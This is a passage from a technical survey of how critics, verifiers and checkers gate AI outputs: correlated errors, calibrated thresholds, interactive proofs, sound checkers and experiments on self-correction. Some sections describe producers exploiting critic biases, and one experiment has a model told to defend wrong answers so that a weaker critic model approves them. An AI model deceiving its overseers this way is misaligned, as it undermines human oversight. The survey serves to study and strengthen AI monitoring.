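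The ceiling also depends on the producer's accuracy. With the same 10% blind spot, the ceiling is 98.9% for a producer that is right 90% of the time, but only about 53% for one that is right 10% of the time. A system that performs well on routine requests may therefore have a much lower ceiling on difficult ones, where users are most likely to want a second opinion.

### When more gates do harm

So far the critic has approved all correct outputs. Real critics also reject some correct work, and they may reject some kinds more often than others, such as valid code in an unusual style. Han therefore lets the true-accept rate β vary between correct outputs too. A further gate then raises precision only if it approves a larger share of the remaining correct outputs than of the remaining wrong ones.

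In his example, α varies as before, and β follows a Beta(8, 4) distribution, with mean two thirds. At the first gate, the critic looks useful because it approves correct outputs more than twice as often as wrong ones. But by the sixth gate, it approves 76% of the remaining correct outputs and 78% of the remaining wrong ones.

| Gates | Precision | Share of all outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 48% |
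| 2 | 75.1% | 31% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 12% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 4% |
| 20 | 62.3% | 0.8% |

Precision peaks at five gates and then falls towards zero, whereas under the independence formula it would keep rising. Precision can fall even if β does not vary. If the critic approved each correct output 90% of the time and α still varied in the same way, precision would start to fall at the sixteenth gate.

The example is less alarming in light of the last column, because a system with twenty such gates would withhold more than 99% of its outputs, and its developers would notice that long before they noticed the fall in precision. A more realistic concern is that adding gates before the peak improves precision only slightly. Going from two gates to five raises it by less than four percentage points and discards more than half of the outputs that had been getting through.

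Whether real critics behave this way depends on how their false rejections are distributed across tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check agents' work. Checkers that rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. So each model's checkers rejected all correct work on some tasks and little on others. If critics that read and judge outputs follow the same pattern, most losses of correct outputs would occur at the first of several gates, and the decline Han describes would be slower or absent.

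### False rejections also cost precision

Han limits the harmful case to systems that cannot ask for another draft, but Bayes' rule does not support this limit. He reasons that when a system retries after each rejection, false rejections reduce throughput but not precision, because whatever the user receives has passed every gate.

For a single gate with p = 0.5 and α = 0.3, precision is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or 76.9%, if the critic approves every correct output. If it approves only two thirds of them, precision falls to 0.333/(0.333 + 0.15), or 69.0%. Retrying doesn't change either figure as long as tasks are equally hard, so once all of 100 tasks have an approved answer, about 77 answers are correct with the first critic and 69 with the second.

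Correct answers are lost because each time the critic rejects a correct draft, the producer writes another, which is wrong half the time, and the critic approves 30% of those wrong drafts. The loss is small only if the producer is almost always right. At p = 0.9, the same drop in β lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. The true-accept rate also appears in the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the law that Zhao and colleagues derive for systems that retry.

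The harmful case therefore also applies to systems that retry. With twenty of Han's gates and unlimited attempts, precision would still be 62%, and the producer would write about 119 drafts for every answer the user received.

### Slow and fast improvement

Failures shrink slowly in Han's result and exponentially in the formulas of Aksu and of Watts and Sokol. The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the most convincing wrong output. The three hypothetical critics below each have an average α of 0.3 and a ρ_v of 0.3, and approve all correct outputs. Half of the producer's outputs are correct.

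| Gates | Critic approves 59% of errors about half the time, and never the rest | Han's example | Critic always approves 11% of errors, and each of the rest 21% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 99.93% | 98.2% | 89.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 89.8% |

Han proves that, as gates accumulate, the share of surviving errors that the next gate approves rises towards the highest α of any error. If the highest α is 0.51, each late gate removes about half of the remaining errors, so failures fall exponentially. If it is 0.97, the decline is still exponential, but each halving takes about 23 gates. In Han's example, some errors have α values arbitrarily close to 1, so improvement keeps slowing down. If a fixed share of errors always passes, improvement eventually stops.

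Aksu's formula uses the same α for every wrong output, so the most convincing error is no more likely to be approved than the average one. Watts and Sokol allow α to vary but require that checkers approve some good output more often than any bad one. In both cases, the exponential result depends on an assumption about how often critics approve the most convincing error, which is the hardest thing about a critic to observe.

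### Estimating the correlation

The simplest estimate of ρ_v needs a set of tasks with known answers. A developer collects outputs that the producer got wrong and has the critic judge each one twice, in separate runs. Suppose that, of 1,000 wrong outputs, the critic approves 153 both times, 294 once and 553 never. That is 600 approvals in 2,000 verdicts, so m_1 is 0.3. The critic approved both times in 15.3% of cases, so m_2 is 0.153. If the two verdicts were independent, it would have done so in about 9% of cases. The formula then gives ρ_v = (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.3.

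The estimate must use the producer's own errors. Planted errors, or another model's, may be easy for this critic to find, which would make the estimate a poor guide to the system in use. The critic's verdicts must also be able to vary. A fixed test program always returns the same verdict on the same output, so its ρ_v is 1 and running it again adds no information.

Han suggests adding gates if ρ_v is small and looking for a different kind of critic if it is large. This rule can mislead. The three critics in the table have the same ρ_v, but their failure rates after ten gates differ by a factor of more than 100. The rule can also mislead when ρ_v is low. If a critic always approved 1% of errors and approved each of the others 29% of the time, ρ_v would be only about 0.02, yet no number of gates could raise precision above 99%.

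The ceiling is much harder to estimate, because a few verdicts cannot show whether an error always passes or nearly always does. Han simulated two critics that differ only in how they treat one tenth of the errors. One approves them every time, which caps precision at 91%, and the other approves them 97% of the time, which in principle permits any precision with enough gates. With five verdicts per error, the two critics' data looked almost identical, since an error approved 97% of the time still passes all five gates 86% of the time. The difference was clear with 50 verdicts per error, which took 200,000 verdicts on 4,000 wrong outputs.

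A rare blind spot, like the rare leak in the access-key example, may not appear in the sample. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli describe the same obstacle for N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs.

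When critics differ from one another, how often each pair agrees does not determine how often all of them approve the same error. Suppose three critics each approve half of all wrong outputs, and the approvals of any two are independent. If all three were independent together, they would all approve one in eight wrong outputs. But they could all approve a quarter of them, if exactly one critic approves each of the rest. Or they could never all approve, if each wrong output is approved by either two critics or none. A developer who wants to know how often a wrong output passes all three has to count those cases directly.

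Han has tested his method only on synthetic data. In his simulations, the two-verdict estimate of ρ_v was 0.274 when the true value was 0.30. A curve fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted 95.4% precision at five gates, and the true figure was 95.3%. But he generated the data from the same kind of Beta distribution that he fitted to them, so the tests show that the estimators work when the model is right, not whether the model describes any real critic.

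### Evidence from real critics

Several measurements of real critics are relevant to parts of the theoretical model, but none estimates ρ_v. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had gpt-4o-mini judge school maths answers from producers of different sizes, without showing it the correct answers. It approved 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. A stronger producer makes subtler mistakes, so a developer who upgrades the producer cannot reuse the old α. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by at most 8.3 when α is 12%, and by at most 1.8 when α is 55%.

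Changing the critic also helped. When a producer with 7 billion parameters answered harder problems, gpt-4o-mini approved 42% of the wrong answers, while gpt-4.1 and gpt-5-mini approved between 5% and 9%. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. All of these models are now old. Because the experiment collected only one verdict per answer, it gives only an average α and cannot show whether a second verdict would have caught errors the first one missed.

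*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to that question by comparing specialised judging models with language models that grade work against written criteria. On the 84 cases where one specialised judge, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected from their usual grading habits. Across all of Jev's errors on the same sets of work, agreement exceeded the expected rate by a smaller margin, 9 to 34 percentage points. Selecting the errors that one judge is most confident about therefore also selects errors that other judges share, much as Han's gates do. The comparison is indirect because these are grading errors, and the study selected them by Jev's confidence rather than through a series of approvals.

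Repeating a critic also helped little in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), where averaging sixteen evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The paper attributes the diminishing gains to biases that the repeated evaluations share on harder examples. Its method averages scores, so the figures don't show how precision would change if any one of the sixteen evaluations could veto an output.

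Critics may share false rejections more often than false approvals. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check whether citations are genuine, two models judged the same 1,119 entries. Both were wrong on 274, most of which were valid citations that both rejected. Both approved 30 fabricated citations. Requiring approval from both models would let those 30 through, and the models' agreement in rejecting valid citations would not alert a developer to the errors.

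### Tasks that every model gets wrong

Shared errors also limit what a system can gain by using several models as producers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers any system that returns one of its models' answers, whether it chooses by routing, voting or another method. If every model gets a task wrong, the system does too, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the co-failure rate, Chen's term for the share of tasks that all the models get wrong.

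Chen measured this rate on 330 competition maths problems, using 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for two models but increasingly too low as the pool grew. Chen attributes the gap to a small group of tasks that are hard for every model, which correlations between pairs cannot reveal. An earlier version of his analysis put the gap at 32-fold because it used the wrong kind of correlation. The corrected gap is about 2.5-fold, an estimate that rests on only 17 tasks.

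The format of the question mattered as much as its subject. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the answer options and asked for free responses, every model failed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Each model has a chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer correctly, and with dozens of models, at least one usually does. Multiple-choice tests will therefore make a group of models look more diverse than it is on open-ended work.

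Chen's limit caps the share of requests a system can answer correctly, but it does not cap precision, the share of approved answers that are correct. If every available answer to 5% of requests is wrong, the system can answer at most 95% of requests correctly, but a good enough critic could still keep precision close to 100% by rejecting every answer to the other 5%. A critic built from one of the same models would have failed on those requests if asked to answer them itself. It may still recognise a wrong answer, since checking is often easier than solving, but the co-failure rate does not measure how often it does.

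## Theory: guarantees that can be proved, and what each assumes

Three methods provide provable guarantees about approval without assuming that critics err independently. A calibrated threshold uses labelled past cases to limit the error rate among returned outputs. An interactive proof limits the chance that any particular false claim is approved, however the producer argues for it. A sound checker, such as a proof checker, gives a guarantee for each output it approves.

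### Calibrated thresholds

Many critics give a score, and the developer has to decide which score counts as approval. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, solved this problem for image classifiers that may answer "don't know", an approach called selective prediction. Their method takes labelled cases, a target error rate r and a small probability δ, and chooses a threshold such that

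Pr(error rate among returned outputs > r) < δ

The error rate here is 1 minus the precision of approved outputs. The probability is over the random draw of labelled cases. If many developers each collected their own sample, fewer than a fraction δ of them would get a threshold that misses the target.

To test one threshold, the developer counts the m labelled cases that pass it and the e cases among them that are wrong. The developer then finds the error rate b at which a sample of m would contain e or fewer errors with probability δ:

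the sum, for j from 0 to e, of C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

The threshold is acceptable if b is at most r.

Suppose accountants have marked 500 past invoice reports as right or wrong, and a critic has scored each from 0 to 100. The company wants at most 5% of returned reports to be wrong, with 95% confidence (r = δ = 0.05).

| Lowest score approved | Reports approved | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound b |
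|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 90 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 80 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 70 | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% |

The company tests the strictest threshold first and stops at the first one that fails, so it approves scores of 90 and above and returns 40% of reports. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses the same order of testing. Because the developer fixes the order in advance, every test can use the full δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead search by repeated halving, which takes nine tests for 500 cases, and divide δ among them. With a ninth of δ, four errors in 200 give a bound of 6.1%, so the threshold of 90 fails.

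Stricter targets need many more labels. Even if the critic approves no wrong report in the sample, a 1% target takes 299 approved cases and a 0.1% target takes 2,995.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of images. With δ = 0.001 and a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 79% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

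Jung and colleagues applied calibration to language models that judge which of two summaries is better. They aimed for 90% agreement with the human majority, used 500 labelled pairs and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. With δ = 0.1, the calibrated judges reached the target in 90.8% of runs and gave a verdict on 56% of pairs. Using GPT-4's confidence without calibration reached the target in only 42% of runs. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate, as a company would by picking 70 in the table, reached it in 47.5%. The guarantee covers only agreement with the people who labelled the data, so a judge can meet it while repeating mistakes those people share.

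### When new requests differ, or the system retries

The theorem assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose 190 of the 200 approved reports in the example used familiar invoice formats, with two of them wrong, and the other ten used unfamiliar formats, also with two wrong. If unfamiliar formats later make up half of approved reports, the expected error rate is about 10.5%. The certified limit would still be 5%, and the company would notice the change only if it kept labelling a random sample of approved reports. Replacing the producer can break the guarantee in the same way, because α depends on the producer.

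Retrying also breaks the guarantee if the developer calibrated the threshold on first attempts. Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that if each attempt on a hopeless task has at least a 5% chance of a misleadingly good result, the chance of releasing something within 20 attempts is at least 63%.

Their remedy compares each new score with a pool of past failures that scored unusually well. A running tally starts at 1 and changes with each comparison, and the system releases an output only when the tally reaches 20. On a task the system cannot solve reliably, the tally does not grow on average, so the chance it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds only if the pool is conservative, meaning that new failures do not tend to outscore those in the pool.

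The result limits how often the system releases an answer on tasks beyond its ability, but not the share of released answers that are wrong, which is the error rate users see. If half of all tasks are beyond its ability and it releases an answer on half of the others, up to 9% of released answers could come from tasks it cannot solve. Mistakes on the solvable tasks add to that share. *E-valuator* (2025) uses similar mathematics to limit the opposite error, in which a monitor raises an alarm about an agent that would have succeeded.

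### Calibrating a debate

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, calibrate each case more finely. Three models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages their beliefs and summarises the debate in two numbers, the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the runner-up. It then looks up the k most similar debates in a labelled set and computes a cautious estimate of the chance that the leading answer is correct:

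L = share correct among the k neighbours − b − √( ln(T·K/δ) / (2k) )

Here b allows for the neighbours being similar but not identical, and the last term allows for the limited sample. T is the number of rounds, and K is the number of neighbourhood sizes the system tries before keeping the one that gives the highest L. If L reaches 1 − r, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the last round the case goes to a human. The debaters also produce the answers, so the statistical bound decides approval, not an independent critic.

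The theorem limits the share of all requests on which the system returns a wrong answer:

Pr(returns an answer and it is wrong) ≤ δ + r + ε

The term ε covers information lost in the two-number summary. The theorem assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones, that b is large enough, and that ε holds for every possible debate that looks safe. The last assumption is demanding, because a confident debate whose transcript contains a visible mistake could violate it. Wang and colleagues set ε at 0.02. Their diagnostics can expose a poor summary but cannot prove that a summary is good enough. If an assumption sometimes fails, the probability of failure adds to the bound.

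| Benchmark | Error rate if it returned every final answer | Permitted wrong answers | Requests answered | Accuracy of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84% | 96.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 76% | 97.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71% | 93.9% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 28% | 88.9% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53% | 82.5% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9% | 70.3% |

The system returned wrong answers on far fewer requests than the budget permitted. But each budget was larger than the error rate of returning every final answer, so a system with no gate would also have met it. Wang and colleagues describe the budgets for GPQA and MuSR as signs of insufficient data rather than settings to deploy. On the other four benchmarks, they found that a plain confidence threshold, tuned to answer the same share of requests, was about as accurate. They claim their system's advantage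 is that a user can set the budget before deployment.

The budgets have to be large partly because the sampling correction is crude. With their settings and 512 neighbours, it subtracts 7.6 percentage points even if every neighbour was correct, so no budget below about 13% could lead to an answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv's exact calculation would subtract about 1.2 points if all 512 neighbours were correct.

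### Interactive proofs

Calibration gives little assurance against a producer that searches for whatever the critic will accept. In an interactive proof, an idea from complexity theory, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest. The verifier asks random questions designed so that, whatever the prover replies, a false claim has a known chance of being rejected.

Freivalds' test lets a critic check a matrix product with much less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. A producer claims that the matrices A and B multiply to C. After the producer has committed to C, the critic picks a random vector t of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Bt) equals Ct. If any entry of C is wrong, the test detects the error at least half the time. A wrong C passes 20 independent tests with a probability below one in a million.

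Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the theory to a human critic who sometimes makes mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a properly executed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the critic executes it properly. Then a false claim passes one check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The critic keeps a tally that starts at 1 and divides it by q̄ after each pass. One failed check rejects the claim. The critic accepts when the tally reaches 1/s, where s is the chosen limit on false acceptance. The soundness theorem states that for every false claim and every strategy the producer could use,

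Pr(accept) ≤ s

On a false claim, each check multiplies the tally by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero. The tally's expected value therefore never rises above 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/s is at most s. The proof does not require the checks to be independent, but the limits on q and c must hold after every possible conversation.

True claims can also fail the checks. If a and c are the same for every check, and the producer answers each check adequately with probability at least a, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (ac)^n. In an example with five Freivalds tests and assumed values for human reliability, the critic accepts a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time.

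The method is less useful when a single fault in a long list is easy to miss. Suppose a conference schedule has 100 requirements, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once, and the critic checks one at random each time. A schedule with a single conflict fails only 1% of checks. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.05, the critic would need 332 passes, and a correct schedule would almost never get through that many without the critic failing it by mistake. A program that checks all 100 requirements once would determine whether the schedule is correct. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because each random vector mixes many entries of C, so a single wrong entry affects at least half of the tests.

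The guarantee also covers only one fixed claim, and each revised draft starts a new review. If a producer submits ten wrong drafts, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 40%. A system that allows retries must therefore choose s to limit the error over the whole series. For example, setting s to 0.5% per draft keeps the chance of accepting any wrong draft in ten attempts to at most 5%.

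### Why a prompted critic does not qualify

An ordinary critic, told to find faults and then approve or reject, has only an average false-accept rate measured on past errors, not a proved value of q. A producer could exploit the critic's biases, such as a preference for long or authoritative answers. If the critic always approves some wrong argument, q = 1 for that argument, and approval is no evidence that it is correct.

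Zhang, Foster and Sedoc report simulations in which a producer model defends its answer to a multiple-choice question and a critic model challenges it. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder collection. In the table, an initial answer counts as approved only if the critic accepted it and the producer never changed it.

| Producer and critic | Questions | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
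|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA, Haiku's approval multiplied the odds that Sonnet's answer was correct by about 4.5. On HLE, it multiplied them by about 0.8, so approval was, if anything, weak evidence against the answer. Approval stopped being useful when the questions became harder, which could not happen if Haiku were guaranteed to reject every false claim.

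The researchers also told Sonnet the correct GPQA answers and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6%), and 18 of 198 (9%) when they also told Sonnet that the critic was a smaller model. The difference could be chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, but the comparison is loose because those mistakes came from questions that are hard for Sonnet, while the deception test used every question. Neither test shows how often Haiku would accept the most persuasive possible wrong arguments.

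A prompted critic can still be used in an interactive proof if acceptance rests on random checks with a known detection rate. In one construction, the critic runs such a check with a fixed probability in each round and otherwise chooses its own question. The chosen questions may find faults, but passing them does not count towards acceptance, so more rounds are needed. If only a fifth of the checks on the conference schedule are random, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

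No people took part in the simulations, so how reliably humans carry out such checks remains unknown.

### Sound checkers

A sound checker gives the strongest guarantee of the three. For a formal statement S and an output y,

if the checker accepts y, then y satisfies S

The false-accept rate with respect to S is therefore zero, however weak the producer is. Retrying until approval lowers precision when the critic is fallible, but here it only takes more time. The guarantee assumes that the checking program has no bugs and that the facts supplied to it are correct.

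Planning is a typical use. A planning problem lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. VAL, a standard plan validator, checks a proposed plan action by action and accepts it only if every action is allowed and the goal holds at the end. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) also uses VAL's result as a reward when training a model to plan.

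In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned this division of labour into a general design. Language models propose plans and help supply knowledge about the problem, and external sound checkers decide which plans to accept. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this keeps the soundness of traditional planning programs without their limits on expressiveness and search. But if a model supplies the list of actions and their effects, VAL can establish only that the plan works if that list is accurate.

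*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a critic of its own answers with sound checkers, which accept only correct answers. It used four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring requires assigning colours so that connected points differ. Blocksworld involves stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

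| Task | One answer, no critic | GPT-4 as critic | Sound checker says right or wrong | Sound checker names the first error | Same prompt up to 25 times, sound checker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

GPT-4's main fault as a critic was rejecting correct answers. It rejected 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans and 96% of correct graph colourings. It approved 4% of correct colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones, so its approval was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong. The system returned its latest attempt when it ran out of rounds, so it was not critic-gated, and false rejections led to wrong answers.

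Detailed feedback clearly helped only in Blocksworld. On the other tasks, asking the same question up to 25 times and letting the checker pick a correct answer worked at least as well as explaining errors. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its rates as a critic are weak evidence about current models, but the sound checker's guarantee does not depend on the model.

Sound checkers exist for few tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) notes that writing one is infeasible for tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, which makes it easier to mistake a language model for an adequate critic. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) extends sound checking to explanations by translating an agent's reasoning about code into a formal representation and checking the steps with verification tools. The guarantee covers the translated steps, so it applies to the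 agent's original reasoning only if the translation is correct.

A deterministic checking program can still be unsound. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) has a language model write small checking programs, then searches for the set that best predicts whether an output is correct. The search raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 55 points. But the programs only approximate correctness, so a developer has to measure their false-accept rate, as with any other critic.

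### The gap between the statement and the intent

Correcting a formal statement may not close the requirement gap, which is the difference between what people need and what the statement specifies. If a user formalises sorting a list as "the output is in ascending order", a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the statement. Adding "the output contains the same items as the input" rules out that program, but no proof can show that the improved statement includes everything the user cares about. Such a proof would need a formal description of the user's intent, which could itself leave something out.

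The risk is greater when a language model writes the statement. *Grading the Graders* (2026) examines Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. Lean establishes that the proof is valid, but the model under test can still supply the statement and the list of cases it should cover. The paper also describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems.

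In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate plans into the input language of a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can violate a stated property. Some translations produce the verdict "unknown" instead of "valid" or "invalid". Counting those as valid can make the method look more reliable than it is. Even a definite verdict can be wrong about the original plan if the translation is wrong, so the study scores the verdicts against known answers.

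Mistranslations may also be more common among approved outputs than among all translations. In a hypothetical example, a model formalises 100 requests and gets ten wrong, mostly by making the statement too easy to prove. The producer proves half of the 90 faithful statements and nine of the ten faulty ones. The checker accepts all 54 proofs, which are valid, but nine (17%) prove something other than what the user asked.

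People can reduce this risk by reading the statement, which is often much shorter than the proof, and by settling it before the work starts. Another model can compare the statement with the request, but the system then depends again on a critic's false-accept rate. Tests and scoring rubrics can also fail to match the request, and they can contain errors of their own.

The gap also affects interactive proofs, because they establish only the formalised claim. Calibration partly avoids it, because a person can label whether past outputs met the need without formalising it. A system can combine the methods, such as a sound checker for the arithmetic in an invoice report and a calibrated threshold for the matching.

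| | Calibrated threshold | Interactive proof | Sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | Average error rate among returned outputs, or among all requests | Chance of accepting each false claim, whatever the producer does | Each output: none that it accepts violates the formal statement |
| Main assumptions | New requests resemble the labelled ones; the labels are right | Every false claim has a known chance of failing each check; the critic executes checks reliably | The checker has no bugs; its input facts are right |
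| How it fails | Requests, producer or retry policy change after calibration | A producer finds a false claim that passes more often than the assumed limit | The statement omits or misstates what the user needs |
| Cost | Hundreds or thousands of labelled cases, and withheld outputs | Repeated checks, and some true claims rejected | Writing the formal statement, and withholding outputs when no attempt passes |
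| Suitable tasks | Frequent, similar requests that people can label, such as sorting documents or judging summaries | Claims that random checks can test, such as matrix products | Proofs, plans and puzzles with exact rules |

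## Experiments on critics: how often they approve wrong work

A prompted critic has no proven limit on its error rates, so developers have to measure its false-accept rate α and its true-accept rate β. Most experiments use questions with known answers and have a model judge its own answers or those of related or unrelated models. The results support separating the critic from the producer, but also show that different critics often miss the same errors.

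### Models that reread their own answers

In 2023, several papers reported that a model could improve an answer by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of these gains to experimenters stopping the review as soon as the answer matched the known solution. This prevented the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. When the known solution was not used to stop the review, accuracy fell. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

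| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

When GPT-3.5 changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than the reverse. Its accuracy rose to 84.3% when the stopping signal was restored. The model could often produce a better answer but could not identify which answers needed replacing.

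Two other comparisons had also made self-checking look more effective than it was. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, writing nine responses in total, reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. On a constrained writing task, an earlier paper had reported a large gain from self-correction. A clearer initial prompt raised the first attempt's score to 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

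These models are old. The experiments also let the model rewrite its answer, so their results combine wrong verdicts with bad rewrites and do not give a false-accept rate.

### The same error in someone else's message

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it does not look for errors in its own text. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting the claim when it appeared there.

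Tsui's "blind spot" measures the relative shortfall between the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it recovers the right answer when a planted error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers 80% of the time from the user's error but only 28% of the time from the same error in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%, but this is not the share of their own errors that models leave uncorrected.

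Tsui also tested natural errors, which models had made themselves and not corrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The new context therefore helped with a small share of natural errors, and the rest may have required knowledge the models lacked. The user's message in Tsui's printed example contains no request to look for mistakes, so a critic with explicit instructions might do better. Still, the gap between planted and natural errors is a reason to be cautious about results based on planted errors, such as Sion and April's.

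Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time in its ordinary mode, 79.3% with "Wait" and 89.4% in its reasoning mode. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary training examples almost never show a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it. The blind spot is therefore a weak reason to give a reasoning model a separate critic.

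### Same model, same family, different family

Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as a critic's precision minus the producer's accuracy. They compared how models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Most of the comparisons between critics use the 21 models trained further after their initial training on text. The other 16 are base models, which had only the initial training.

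Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. More capable models had higher false-accept rates on their own answers and on those from their own family, but slightly lower rates on answers from other families. Lu and colleagues show these results in charts and do not state the sizes of the gains in the text.

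They then measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were by converting the text into numerical vectors and comparing them. Critics approved more wrong answers from producers whose solutions were more like their own. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. This suggests that model family only roughly predicts whether two models will make the same mistakes. For example, the researchers counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Qwen3 succeeded Qwen2.5.

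Critics helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Lu and colleagues add that checking a matrix product has no shortcut comparable to those for Sudoku. Freivalds' test does greatly reduce the computation needed, but a critic benefits only if someone builds the test into its procedure.

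### Why stronger models gained little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had already checked their work while writing it, so a further check found little. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "reconsider". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the families that gained more from self-checking. The explanation fits Tsui's results for reasoning models, but it rests on a comparison of four families, and a model can write such a phrase without finding an error.

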